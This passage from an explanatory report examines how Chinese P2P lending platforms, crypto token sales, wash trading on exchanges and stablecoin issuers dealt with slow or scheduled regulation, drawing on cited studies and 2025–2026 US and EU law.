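A lawyer in Shenzhen said in an interview that a platform trying to comply seemed to need approval from seven departments to register there. The platform also had to keep its money at a bank with a subsidiary in the city, which ruled out small banks, and large ones were not interested. Executives at another company said that small banks had charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year to hold customers' money, while big banks now charged 1 million to 2 million. Because the rules still set no minimum capital, they did not keep out weak firms, even though they burdened careful ones.

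Reuters' *In China, P2P insiders say regulatory shortcomings have choked industry* quoted former regulators who said that regulating the platforms had fallen to poorly staffed local governments. Fincera, once the largest platform in Hebei province, told Reuters that the provincial finance bureau had not responded to 200 of its reports and requests.

The timing of the losses seems at first to support the view that the rules caused them. In Wangdai Zhijia's tally, platforms that had failed by the end of 2017 owed 33 billion yuan to 576,000 investors. Failures in 2018 added about 143 billion yuan and 1.6 million investors. The tally appears to leave out Ezubao, which had more victims than the tally's total for 2015, but even with Ezubao added, 2018 was worse than all the earlier years together. Between June and August 2018, as the first registration deadline passed, 243 platforms failed.

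But losses from careless lending also take time to appear, so both explanations predict a late peak. The way the platforms failed is more informative. As closures spread, lenders lost confidence and pulled out their money, which caused further closures, and some borrowers may have stopped paying in the hope that their platform would close before it could sue them. Changing deadlines and leaked drafts probably added to the panic, though so did a wider official campaign against risky finance. Such a run is far more dangerous to a platform that owes its lenders money than to one that only introduced them to borrowers, and almost all Chinese platforms had taken on such debts during the years of waiting for rules.

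The delay in regulating did the deeper harm, though the way the rules arrived made the collapse faster and wider. A ban on guarantees in 2012 would have required about 200 platforms to unwind their promises. By 2016 there were over 2,400 platforms, lending almost a hundred times as much. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, and by the following February police had recovered just over 80 billion of it, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

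### What lenders could see

Of the 6,292 platform closures that Huang counts, about three-quarters happened for reasons such as a shortage of cash or the owner's decision to stop. In the rest, the owner ran away (1,219) or regulators investigated possible fraud (397). Future Nexus, whose founder organised industry conferences, recalled platforms that "meant well" but could not make online lending work.

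Chen, Deakin and colleagues found in interviews that platforms commonly reimbursed lenders for bad loans even where they had no legal duty to. They attribute this over-compliance to the social norms that govern informal lending in China. Platforms also had a commercial reason to reimburse lenders, who would soon have left a platform that let them lose money.

On-time repayment was easier for lenders to check than anything else about a platform, but it was almost no guide to the platform's health. A Ponzi scheme also pays everyone in full until it collapses, so a fraudulent platform could show the same perfect record as an honest one. Similarly, a crypto exchange can show heavy trading that it has faked.

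Some signs were more useful. He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that platforms were less likely to go bankrupt or have their owners abscond if they were large, had listed companies as major shareholders or disclosed more. A careful lender could have used all three signs, though Ezubao was also large. Chen, Hu and Zhang summarise research which found that ties to a state-owned company attracted lenders even at lower interest rates. This gave other platforms a reason to hint at state backing they did not have.

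Making platforms disclose more might not have solved this. Huang argues that if only some platforms must reveal their risks, inexperienced lenders will move to the rest, which look safer because they reveal nothing. Fraud also harmed sound platforms. After Ezubao fell, surviving platforms faced more defaults and had to pay higher premiums to cover lenders' losses, according to Li's *Essays on the Economics of Peer to Peer Lending*.

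Regulators had much the same difficulty as lenders in telling platforms apart. Chen, Deakin and colleagues conclude that identifying the Ponzi schemes and unlicensed banks would have taken too long and carried too much political risk, so the government closed every platform. In late 2019 Li Yong, the founder of a Hebei platform called Qingyidai, insisted that his company fully complied with the rules and that small businesses depended on firms like his. Even if he was right, his platform would have had to close within a year, like the others.

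## Crypto token sales and trading platforms

In 2017, 453 projects raised an estimated $6.58 billion by selling digital tokens over the internet, and another 684 raised $17.47 billion in the first half of 2018 (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, 2019). Hardly any of the sellers registered with a securities regulator.

A crypto token is an entry in a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so holders need not trust a bank or company to keep it. Whoever knows the entry's private key, a kind of long password, can transfer the token. Bitcoin was the first widely used ledger of this kind. Ethereum, which opened in 2015, added smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that move tokens when someone meets their conditions. With a standard template, anyone could create a token in about fifty lines of code by choosing a name, a ticker symbol and a quantity.

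### How a token sale raised money

In a token sale, the promoters published a "whitepaper" describing a product they planned to build, and put a smart contract on Ethereum. Buyers sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to the contract and received new tokens. The promoters could sell the ether for dollars to pay their staff, and buyers could resell their tokens on an exchange, often long before the product existed. No Wall Street bank had backed such a sale, and nobody outside the project had to approve the whitepaper.

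Cohney and colleagues illustrate a token sale with a soft-drink start-up. Instead of selling shares, it sells "Colacoins", the only money its vending machines will accept once it has built them. Buyers own no part of the company. Their coins gain value if people want the drinks and the company does not issue too many coins, so buyers depend on the founders to build the machines and limit the supply. The fifty largest token sales of 2017 raised about $2.6 billion in total. By January 2019, eleven of the ventures behind them had not produced even a demonstration version.

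### Was a token a security?

The SEC applied the *Howey* test to tokens, as it had to Prosper's loan notes, so much depended on whether buyers expected profits from the efforts of others. A Colacoin that can be spent at a working vending machine resembles a gift card. Someone who buys one before the machines exist is betting on the founders, which looks much more like buying a share.

Unlike a loan note, a token might be a security when first sold and something else three years later, because holders no longer rely on the original promoters once independent developers maintain the network. Promoters knew this. In 2016 the lawyer Marco Santori advised them that the more unaffiliated developers a project had, the less likely buyers' profits were to count as coming from "the efforts of others".

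In July 2017 the SEC reported that tokens sold by the DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, were securities, but it brought no charges. In December it acted against Munchee, the maker of a restaurant-review app, which had planned to raise $15 million by selling tokens. Munchee had said people would spend the token in the app, but it had also promoted the token as likely to rise in value. The company stopped the sale on its second day, refunded the buyers and paid no fine.

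Issuers therefore had warning for most of the boom. Almost three-quarters of the money in the totals above dates from 2018, after both decisions, though that share includes one very large sale that began the previous summer.

### Foundations, blocked buyers and contracts for the wealthy

Some issuers sold their tokens through a foreign entity. A Swiss foundation would run the sale and then pay a company, often American, to write the software. Storj, a file-storage project, sold through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Nineteen of the fifty largest projects had their headquarters in the United States, six in Singapore and five in Switzerland. Cohney and colleagues note that many promoters had set themselves up in ways that made their assets hard for American courts to reach. But US securities law also covers foreign sellers who offer securities to Americans. The Tezos sale raised about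 $232 million through a Swiss foundation in 2017. Buyers sued the American company behind it and settled for $25 million in 2020.

Other issuers tried to exclude Americans. Polybius, which planned a digital bank, printed a notice on each page of its prospectus that its tokens were unregistered and not for sale to Americans without an exemption. If such a restriction works, the issuer has stayed out of the American market. But the restrictions were often weak. Block.one, which raised about $4 billion for its EOS token over the year to June 2018, blocked American internet addresses but did not check who its buyers were, and it advertised in Times Square. Some Americans bought the tokens. The SEC fined Block.one $24 million in 2019, about 0.6% of what it had raised.

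The most elaborate response was the simple agreement for future tokens, or SAFT, in which a wealthy investor paid upfront for a right to receive tokens when the network was ready. The issuer conceded that the agreement was a security and sold it under the 2013 rule that allows unregistered sales to wealthy investors. The theory was that the tokens themselves would not be securities, because they would be useful in a working network by the time investors received them. Filecoin, a data-storage project, raised over $200 million this way in 2017 and had still not released a token when Cohney and colleagues checked.

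Two American judges refused to treat the early sale of tokens to investors as separate from the later sale to the public. Telegram, the messaging company, had raised $1.7 billion from 175 buyers. In March 2020 a judge treated that sale and the buyers' expected resale to the public as a single scheme and stopped Telegram from delivering the tokens. Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty. Kik, another messaging company, had raised nearly $100 million, about half from wealthy investors through agreements to deliver tokens later and the rest from the public. It lost its case that September and paid a $5 million penalty.

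A SAFT did some good by keeping small savers out of the riskiest stage. But it was still regulatory arbitrage to the extent that the issuer expected wealthy buyers to resell quickly to people who could not lawfully have bought directly from the issuer.

### What the largest sales promised and what they coded

Supporters of token sales argued that buyers did not need securities law because smart contracts would enforce the promoters' promises automatically. Cohney and colleagues tested this claim on the fifty largest sales of 2017. They read each project's whitepaper, sale terms and marketing, then checked whether its software contained the protections those documents promised.

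The researchers looked for three protections for buyers. Supply limits stop promoters from diluting buyers' holdings by creating more tokens. Lock-ups prevent insiders from selling their tokens immediately and abandoning the project. Commitments to destroy some tokens are usually meant to make the rest scarcer. The researchers could read the code of 45 projects.

| Protection | Projects that promised it | Promised and coded it | Promised but did not code it |
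|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Lock-up of insiders' tokens | 36 | 11 | 25 |
| Destruction of tokens | 19 | 12 | 7 |

Lock-ups matter most when a buyer fears that the founders will take the money and leave, but projects put lock-ups into code less often than their other promises.

The researchers also checked whether promoters could change the rules after the sale. A promoter can keep this power by having the main smart contract take its instructions from a second one, which the promoter can replace. Promoters had some power of this kind in twelve of the fifty projects, and in eight of those twelve they had not told buyers. Three other projects had told buyers that the tokens could change, though their code did not allow it.

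Polybius disclosed only part of its power to change the project's smart contracts. Its terms said that the team could change them if two-thirds of token holders' votes approved. But the code let the team propose an entirely new contract, which took effect after three days for every holder who had not opted out. Holders who missed the proposal would have accepted the new contract without knowing it.

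Of the 49 projects that the researchers could score, 35 had at least one mismatch across four categories: the three protections and undisclosed powers to make changes. Monaco, a payment-card project, had mismatches in all four categories.

Founders may keep promises that are not written into code, and a court may enforce them, though Cohney and colleagues think it unclear whether whitepapers are legally binding. The researchers also reviewed the sales as a sophisticated investor with limited time would, so they may have missed some protections. Each sale raised more than $20 million, so the sample is unlikely to be typical of the whole market, though one would expect these sales to be among the more careful.

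Buyers seem not to have checked the code. Using price data, the law professor Robert Bartlett found that tokens whose promoters promised lock-ups or limited supply earned higher returns, but that coding those promises made no consistent difference. Of the five most popular English-language sites that rated token sales, only one gave any information about code, and it gave little. A promoter could therefore get the benefit of a promise without making it binding. This is only a correlation, and better projects may simply have made more promises. Still, the code was public, and buyers' apparent failure to read it weakens the argument that openness could replace supervision.

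### Exchanges and faked trades

Most buyers and sellers of tokens meet on exchanges, which earn a fee on each trade. In 2015 New York began requiring companies that store or exchange cryptocurrency for people in the state to hold a licence, the BitLicense. Licence holders must keep enough capital, protect customers' assets, guard against money laundering and submit to inspections. In February 2018 the state's Department of Financial Services also told them to adopt measures against market manipulation. By June 2020 it had licensed 25 companies, six of which ran exchanges.

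Exchanges want to look busy, because traders prefer a market where they can buy and sell quickly. Sites such as CoinMarketCap ranked exchanges by reported trading volume, and new customers used the rankings to choose an exchange. An exchange could move up by wash trading, in which the same party is on both sides of a trade. Coinsquare, a Canadian exchange, admitted in 2020 to about 840,000 wash trades totalling some 590,000 bitcoins.

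Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, estimated how common wash trading was using every trade in bitcoin, ether, litecoin and XRP against the dollar on 29 exchanges from 9 July to 3 November 2019. They counted exchanges with a New York licence as regulated and applied three tests to trade sizes.

The first test looks at the leading digit of each trade. In numbers that span several orders of magnitude, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

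log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

so about 30.1% of genuine trade sizes should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. A crude program that picks sizes evenly between 1 and 10 coins produces each first digit about 11% of the time.

The second test checks whether trade sizes cluster at round numbers. People tend to trade in amounts such as 0.5 or 2 bitcoins, while a program that generates random amounts rarely produces round ones. The researchers looked for clusters at multiples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 units, where a unit is the smallest amount in which people usually count each currency.

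The third test used the largest trades. In most financial markets these follow a power law: the share of trades larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. If α is 1.5, trades above 100 coins are about 3% as common as trades above 10. Someone faking volume tends to keep orders small to avoid attention, which leaves too few large trades and bends the line.

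The regulated exchanges passed the tests. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of them, and the more obscure ones failed more than 60%. A single failure could have an innocent cause, such as a popular trading program with unusual order sizes, but that is less likely when an exchange fails several different tests.

### Estimating the fake volume

To estimate the volume of fake trades, Cong and colleagues used the ratio of unrounded to rounded trades. Genuine customers also make unrounded trades, some of them through programs, so the researchers took the normal ratio from the regulated exchanges and treated any unrounded volume above it as fake. If R is an exchange's rounded volume, U its unrounded volume and r the normal ratio, the fake share is

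(U − r × R) / (U + R).

Suppose customers on the regulated exchanges trade 3 coins in unrounded amounts for each coin in rounded amounts, so r is 3. An unregulated exchange reports 1,000 coins of trade, 50 in rounded amounts and 950 in unrounded amounts. At the same ratio, the 50 coins traded in rounded amounts imply 150 coins of genuine unrounded trade. The other 800 coins, 80% of the reported volume, are fake.

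The estimate depends on r. If the second exchange attracts more customers who trade by program, and its true ratio is 6, the fake share falls to 65%. At a ratio of 10 it falls to 45%. The method can also understate the fraud if some of the rounded trades are fake, because it counts them and a proportional number of unrounded trades as genuine.

By this method, an average of 77.5% of the volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake, and the median was 79.1%. After allowing for observable differences between exchanges, Cong and colleagues still estimated that more than 70% of the volume on the more obscure ones was fake. They also cite later work by Aloosh and Li that supports the detection methods, using leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct exchange, to show that individual traders filled their own orders.

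Applying these shares to the whole market gives an estimate for the first quarter of 2020 of more than $4.5 trillion of fake trades in ordinary buying and selling, and more than $1.5 trillion in derivatives. These totals are much less certain than the shares, because they extend results from a four-month sample of four currencies to a different period and other kinds of trade.

Wash trades that made up 70% of an exchange's reported volume raised its position in CoinMarketCap's ranking by 46 places. Newer exchanges and those with fewer users faked more, as one would expect of firms with less reputation to lose. After the researchers first circulated their results in late 2019, several ranking sites began to use measures besides volume, at least one of them because of the study.

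### What the comparison cannot show

Regulated exchanges did not fake trades, but the licence may not be the reason. An exchange that planned to fake its volume had little reason to apply to New York, where it would face inspections and severe penalties. The state also turned applicants away. In April 2019 it rejected Bittrex, a Seattle exchange, largely for weak controls against money laundering. Licensed exchanges might therefore have looked cleaner than the rest even if New York had never inspected them after granting the licence.

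The benchmark also rests on very few firms, since one of the six licensed exchanges sold only futures and options. If the licensed exchanges' customers differ from those of foreign exchanges, the normal ratio is wrong for other exchanges.

Chen, Hu and Zhang used the Hangzhou office move to get around a similar problem with Chinese lending platforms. Cong and colleagues had no comparable event, so they would have needed to follow exchanges before and after licensing, or to compare exchanges that were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected. There were too few cases for either method.

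Customers can use a licence to identify honest exchanges even if it only attracts firms that were already honest. Whether licensing makes firms honest matters much more to a government considering a compulsory licence for every exchange, because dishonest firms would then have to apply too.

### Coinbase, Kraken and Binance

Coinbase, an American exchange, obtained its New York licence in January 2017. It legally needed the licence to serve New Yorkers, so obtaining it was compliance rather than over-compliance. The licence did not prevent misconduct. In March 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, fined Coinbase $6.5 million. A former employee had made wash trades in 2016, before the licence, and two of the company's own trading programs had sometimes traded with each other until September 2018, after it. In January 2023 New York fined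 Coinbase $50 million for poor checks against money laundering and required it to spend another $50 million on improving them.

Kraken, another American exchange, left New York in August 2015, when the licence took effect, because it thought compliance would cost more than the state's customers were worth. It kept serving most other states, and in 2020 it obtained a bank charter in Wyoming, whose law was friendlier to crypto companies. Its chief executive, Jesse Powell, argued in 2018 that regulation "doesn't matter to most crypto traders". The ranking results suggest he was right, at least about traders who chose exchanges by volume. In 2023 Kraken paid the SEC $30 million over a service that paid customers a return for locking up their tokens.

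Binance, which opened in 2017, ran its main exchange from outside the United States and for years would not say where its headquarters were. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and send them to a separate company, Binance.US. According to US prosecutors, it helped its most valuable American customers hide where they were. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating money-laundering, licensing and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

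| Exchange | Approach to regulation | Largest US penalty | SEC suit over unregistered trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Obtained a New York licence | $50 million, plus $50 million of compliance spending | Filed June 2023, dropped February 2025 |
| Kraken | Left New York, served other states | $30 million | Filed November 2023, dropped March 2025 |
| Binance | Operated from abroad | $4.3 billion | Filed June 2023, dropped May 2025 |

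The penalties differ enormously, but the licensed firm did not always pay less. Coinbase, which was licensed, paid more than Kraken, partly because New York could inspect Coinbase and an inspected firm is more likely to be caught. Binance's penalty was heavy, at about three times the $1.35 billion in fees that the CFTC accused it of wrongly earning from American customers, but that comparison leaves out the value of becoming the largest exchange in the world.

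The SEC sued all three exchanges in 2023 for operating without registering, arguing that some of the tokens they listed were securities, and dropped the cases in 2025 without a penalty. When it dropped the Coinbase suit, it said it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and had not reassessed the merits. This use of enforcement discretion helped the company that had spent years abroad as much as the one that had asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules.

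### US law in late 2026

Congress has passed a law for stablecoins, tokens that promise a fixed value, but no law for crypto trading in general. The main proposal is the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. It would create registration categories for exchanges, brokers and dealers, according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment. A token could also move from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's once its blockchain was certified as "mature". This resembles promoters' long-standing argument that a token could outgrow securities law.

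The bill failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when it received 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported critics' objection that most of the oversight would go to the CFTC, a far smaller agency than the SEC. Industry executives denied that they were trying to escape scrutiny. Ryan VanGrack, a vice chair of Coinbase, told reporters before the vote, "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated."

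Coinbase has reason to want this particular regulation because it would burden newcomers more than Coinbase and protect Coinbase from another change of policy at the SEC. The industry's main campaign group, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent about $169.5 million over the 2026 election cycle, according to a newsletter by crypto research regulation lab (2026), *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*. The industry spent more than $24 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but he won in November, and Democrats took both chambers of Congress.

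The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January 2027. In November, Senator Cynthia Lummis, who supports the CLARITY Act, argued that the bill now closes a loophole that had worried Democrats (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In a study it co-wrote, the exchange Bybit called passage by 3 January possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

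Meanwhile, the SEC is making its own rules. In March 2026 it and the CFTC issued a joint interpretation of when a token that is not itself a security can still be sold as part of one. In August the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which the law firm WilmerHale describes in *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). The proposal would let issuers raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million in any twelve months, without full registration. The fifty largest sales of 2017 raised an average of about $52 million, so many would have fitted under the higher limit. The proposal does not specify whether exchanges must register. Public comments closed on 20 October, and the SEC has not announced a final rule.

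In September the SEC also let some crypto projects support trading in tokenised shares (tokens that represent ordinary company stock) for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has since said that staff should begin formal rulemaking on tokenised securities in the coming months, CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reported.

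A later commission can withdraw an interpretation or exemption far more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so an exchange that lists a token today relies partly on the SEC's current leadership. The three exchanges sued in 2023 had also operated under commissions that left them alone.

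## Stablecoin issuers waiting for a law with a known start date

American crypto exchanges are still waiting for Congress, but stablecoin issuers already have a law. Most issuers promise that each coin will be worth one dollar. The European Union adopted stablecoin rules in 2023 and the United States did so in 2025, and both set start dates well after adoption.

Once a law has passed, a stablecoin issuer can no longer prevent it by restraining itself. Complying early can still win customers who prefer a licensed coin, and it can get the issuer a licence while its competitors are still applying. The issuer can also try to change the details before the law takes effect.

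### Why the reserve matters

A trading firm that wants one million stablecoins worth $1 each sends the issuer $1 million. The issuer creates the coins and invests the money as its reserve. When customers return coins, the issuer pays them dollars and destroys the coins. In the meantime it keeps the interest, as PayPal once did on its customers' balances. If the reserve earns 4%, a million coins bring in $40,000 a year.

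Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, and Circle issues USDC, the second largest. About $179 billion of USDT was on its two main ledgers, Tron and Ethereum, on 30 September 2026, according to a Korean news report (채, 2026, *트론 USDT 923억 달러로 이더리움보다 57억 달러 앞서…유통량 절반 넘게 쏠렸다*).

An issuer earns more if it takes risks with the reserve, and holders can't easily see whether it does. In October 2021 the CFTC fined Tether $41 million for claiming that dollars fully backed its stablecoin, USDT. Tether had held enough to back it fully on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month sample between 2016 and 2018.

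A stablecoin can fall below its peg even when its reserve is cautious. In March 2023 Circle had $3.3 billion, about 8% of its reserve, at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Losing all of it would still have left about 92 cents behind each coin, but USDC fell below 88 cents before the government guaranteed the deposits.

### Europe: Circle applied and Tether did not

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) came into force in June 2023. Its stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024, and its rules for exchanges and other crypto services from 30 December 2024. Exchanges already serving Europeans could carry on without a licence until July 2026, though member states could shorten that period.

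Under MiCA, the issuer of a dollar coin needs a licence as a bank or an e-money institution. It must redeem coins at face value and keep at least 30% of the reserve in bank deposits, or 60% if the coin is large enough to count as "significant". Circle received a French licence on 1 July 2024, the day after the stablecoin rules began to apply.

Tether never sought authorisation under MiCA. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, argued that forcing an issuer to hold huge uninsured bank deposits would make its coin less safe. Circle's experience with Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this argument. But MiCA would also have barred the bitcoin, gold and loans in Tether's reserve, so the deposit rule was not its only obstacle.

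At first it was unclear whether an exchange could keep listing a coin whose issuer had no licence. In January 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, told national regulators to make sure exchanges stopped listing such coins by the end of March. Borri and Shakhnov collected the dates on which 14 large exchanges removed USDT trading for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026). The table leaves out four exchanges for which they give neither a removal date nor a licence date.

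| Exchange | Removed USDT trading in Europe | EU licence |
|---|---|---|
| OKX | 18 March 2024 | 27 January 2025 |
| Coinbase | 13 December 2024 | 20 June 2025 |
| Bitstamp | 31 January 2025 | 16 May 2025 |
| Gemini | 28 February 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
| Kraken | 31 March 2025 | 26 June 2025 |
| Binance | 31 March 2025 | none listed |
| KuCoin | 11 May 2025 | 28 November 2025 |
| Gate | 11 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
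| HTX | 11 May 2025 | none listed |
| Bybit | none listed | 29 May 2025 |

Only OKX acted before the stablecoin rules took effect. Coinbase acted about two weeks before the rules for exchanges took effect, and the others waited until after that date. Two of them removed USDT on the last day ESMA had allowed, and three removed it about six weeks late. Most exchanges thus waited until a regulator said plainly what it required, even though the start date had been written into law two years earlier.

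The exchanges that wanted a licence were more careful than the table's late dates suggest. All seven with dates for both events removed USDT between seven weeks and ten months before they received the licence. An applicant has good reason not to break the regulator's rules while its application is pending. But for the exchanges that acted around ESMA's deadline, this order may be weak evidence of caution, since most licences came after the deadline anyway.

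### Did USDT lose its market?

Borri and Shakhnov compared trading in the 15 days before and after 1 April 2025. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share of combined USDC and USDT trading rose only from 17.7% to 18.2%. USDT kept more than four-fifths of the trade, even though the exchanges that removed it for Europeans had handled half of the sample's volume in the two coins.

They found a larger shift on exchanges with more EU visitors. On Bitstamp, Coinbase, Gemini and Kraken, which each drew more than 10% of their web visitors from the EU, USDC's share rose by about 5 percentage points. On the other ten exchanges it fell by about 1, a difference of roughly 6 points. Almost all of this difference came from USDT trading, which fell by about 20% relative to the other exchanges. USDC trading hardly changed, so Circle's larger share did not clearly bring it more business.

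The timing makes it hard to attribute this shift to the removals. Of the four exchanges, only Kraken removed USDT at the end of March, the date tested. The other three had removed it one to three and a half months earlier. Yet when Borri and Shakhnov left Kraken out, the estimated effect grew by 29%. When they instead used each exchange's own removal date, the effect shrank by almost half and could easily have been chance (p = 0.14).

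President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs on 2 April may also have affected the market in early April, when trading in both coins rose by more than half. The figures cover each exchange's customers worldwide, so they can't be used to isolate what Europeans did. All four exchanges have many American customers, who may have reacted differently from traders elsewhere.

The overall result is more certain. Tether lost little by staying out of Europe, because most USDT trading took place on exchanges that served few Europeans, and those exchanges kept offering it to their other customers.

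### America: the date came before the rules

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that comes first, according to the law firm Chapman (2026). From then, only approved issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, and they must hold safe assets such as cash and short-term Treasury bills.

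Congress gave regulators a year to write those rules. They missed the deadline, as The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* reported, but the January start date did not change. If they had finished on time, the law would have started in mid-November 2026, and issuers would have had 120 days to read the final text and adapt. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its 721-page final rule on 21 October, which left issuers 89 days. A lawyers' guide, Law360's *Tips for issuers left in lurch without Genius Act final rules*, had warned that each day of delay would cut into issuers' time to prepare.

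Other rules are still unfinished. The Federal Reserve proposed its own only on 24 September (Campbell 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). By early December, the credit union regulator had sent the final version of its rules to the White House for review (Marquez 2026, *GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules for Credit Unions Reach White House*). The OCC left the money-laundering and sanctions rules to a separate process with the Treasury (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

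Issuers will generally need approval to keep issuing after 18 January, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Issuers Face January Approval Deadline Under GENIUS Act* (2026). The GENIUS Act lets regulators exempt an issuer for up to a year if its federal application is still pending on that day, which gives issuers a reason to file early even if approval is slow. State-supervised issuers lack this protection, and CoinLab's *Six senators urge Treasury to shield state stablecoin issuers* (2026) describes a request to extend it to them.

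Circle applied to the OCC for a national trust bank charter on 30 June 2025, less than three weeks before Trump signed the GENIUS Act, and received conditional approval that December. It had backed the legislation and was already marketing itself as the regulated alternative to Tether, so it stood to benefit from a law that burdened its main rival.

Tether split its business. In September 2025 it announced a second coin, USAT, for the American market, and launched it in January 2026, a year before the law's start date. Anchorage Digital Bank, which already had a federal charter, issues USAT. USDT remained offshore, with its existing reserve and customers.

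USAT complied early, but it also let Tether offer Americans an approved coin without changing USDT, which earns Tether nearly all its money. Binance had done much the same with Binance.US. Tether has more time to decide what to do about USDT, because the Act doesn't ban exchanges from selling unapproved coins to Americans until July 2028. A foreign issuer can also qualify if it registers with the OCC and the Treasury judges its home country's rules comparable.

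The known start dates therefore led some firms to comply early, mainly those that expected a licence to bring them business. Circle sought approval on both continents, while Tether complied early only in the United States, with a new coin. But the dates can't be the only reason, since Circle would probably have wanted a licence for its institutional customers anyway.

### Interest by another name

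The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest to people who hold their coins. Banks wanted this ban because they feared customers would move savings out of bank accounts. But the Act does not expressly stop an exchange from paying its customers for holding the same coin.

Suppose a Coinbase customer keeps $1,000 of USDC on the exchange and Circle's reserve earns 4%, or $40 a year. If Circle paid the customer $35 of that, it would break the ban once the Act took effect. Instead, Circle has a contract to pass most of the interest on coins held at Coinbase to Coinbase, which can pay the customer $35 as a "reward". *What Is a Stablecoin Reward* (Daodu, 2026) traces the money from the Federal Reserve through Circle and Coinbase to the customer.

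The customer has the same coin, return and risk in both cases, and only the payer differs. That makes it regulatory arbitrage, though Coinbase did not invent the arrangement to get around the Act, since it had been paying rewards on USDC since 2019. The exchanges gained by keeping an existing business out of the ban, even though the ban made little sense unless it covered that business.

In Europe, MiCA had already closed this route by forbidding both issuers and crypto service providers to pay interest on such coins. It treats any benefit tied to how long a customer holds them as interest. Coinbase ended USDC rewards for European customers on 1 December 2024, four weeks before MiCA's rules for exchanges began to apply, but defended such rewards where the law did not cover exchanges.

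American banking groups wrote to Congress in August 2025, a few weeks after the Act passed, to ask it to close the "loopholes", PYMNTS reported. They argued that banks lend out deposits, so money that leaves for stablecoins reduces local lending. The argument is stronger for small banks than for the banking system as a whole. When Circle buys a Treasury bill with a customer's dollars, the seller receives those dollars and probably deposits them somewhere. Total deposits may change little, but a small-town bank can still lose the savings permanently.

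In February 2026 the OCC sided with the banks. The Act bans payments made "solely" for holding, using or retaining a stablecoin. According to the law firm Dechert's *GENIUS Act*, the OCC proposed to presume that an issuer was paying interest if it had a contract to pay yield to an affiliate or related company that in turn paid yield to holders. To rebut the presumption, the issuer would have had to prove its case. The presumption would probably have covered Circle's arrangement with Coinbase.

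The Blockchain Association, which represents the crypto industry, replied that the presumption went beyond what Congress intended. The OCC dropped it in the final rule. Exchanges still cannot offer rewards simply for holding a coin, but the OCC will judge rewards for other activities case by case, according to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026). Lending coins to a "liquidity pool", a shared fund that other people trade against, may qualify.

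The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms". On paper, the rule changes the status quo by barring rewards for merely holding a coin, so the banks' complaint makes more sense as a point about the burden of proof. The proposal would have required an issuer to show that an arrangement complied, whereas the OCC now has to find the ones that don't.

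Congress tried to settle the dispute in the Senate version of the Clarity Act. The bill would have given regulators a year to define which rewards were not equivalent to interest on a bank deposit. It would also have let them stop payments they had previously allowed if community banks, those with under $10 billion in assets, had serious deposit losses. Kim (2026), in *Don't let last-minute changes scuttle the CLARITY Act*, called the rewards section a hard-won compromise and warned that rewording it would endanger the bill. The bill failed in the Senate six days later, which left the question to the OCC.

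The exchanges used part of the 18-month wait to win a looser rule. Next, an exchange could require a small task for each reward, such as making one payment a month, and argue that it was paying for the activity rather than the balance. The OCC would then have to decide how much a customer must do before a reward stops being interest.

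## Genetic tests sold to consumers and tests made in laboratories

In November 2007 the Californian start-up 23andMe began selling genetic health reports directly to the public for $999. Customers mailed in a tube of saliva and some weeks later could read online how their DNA affected their risk of diseases such as diabetes. They did not need to go through a doctor, and no government agency had checked the predictions.

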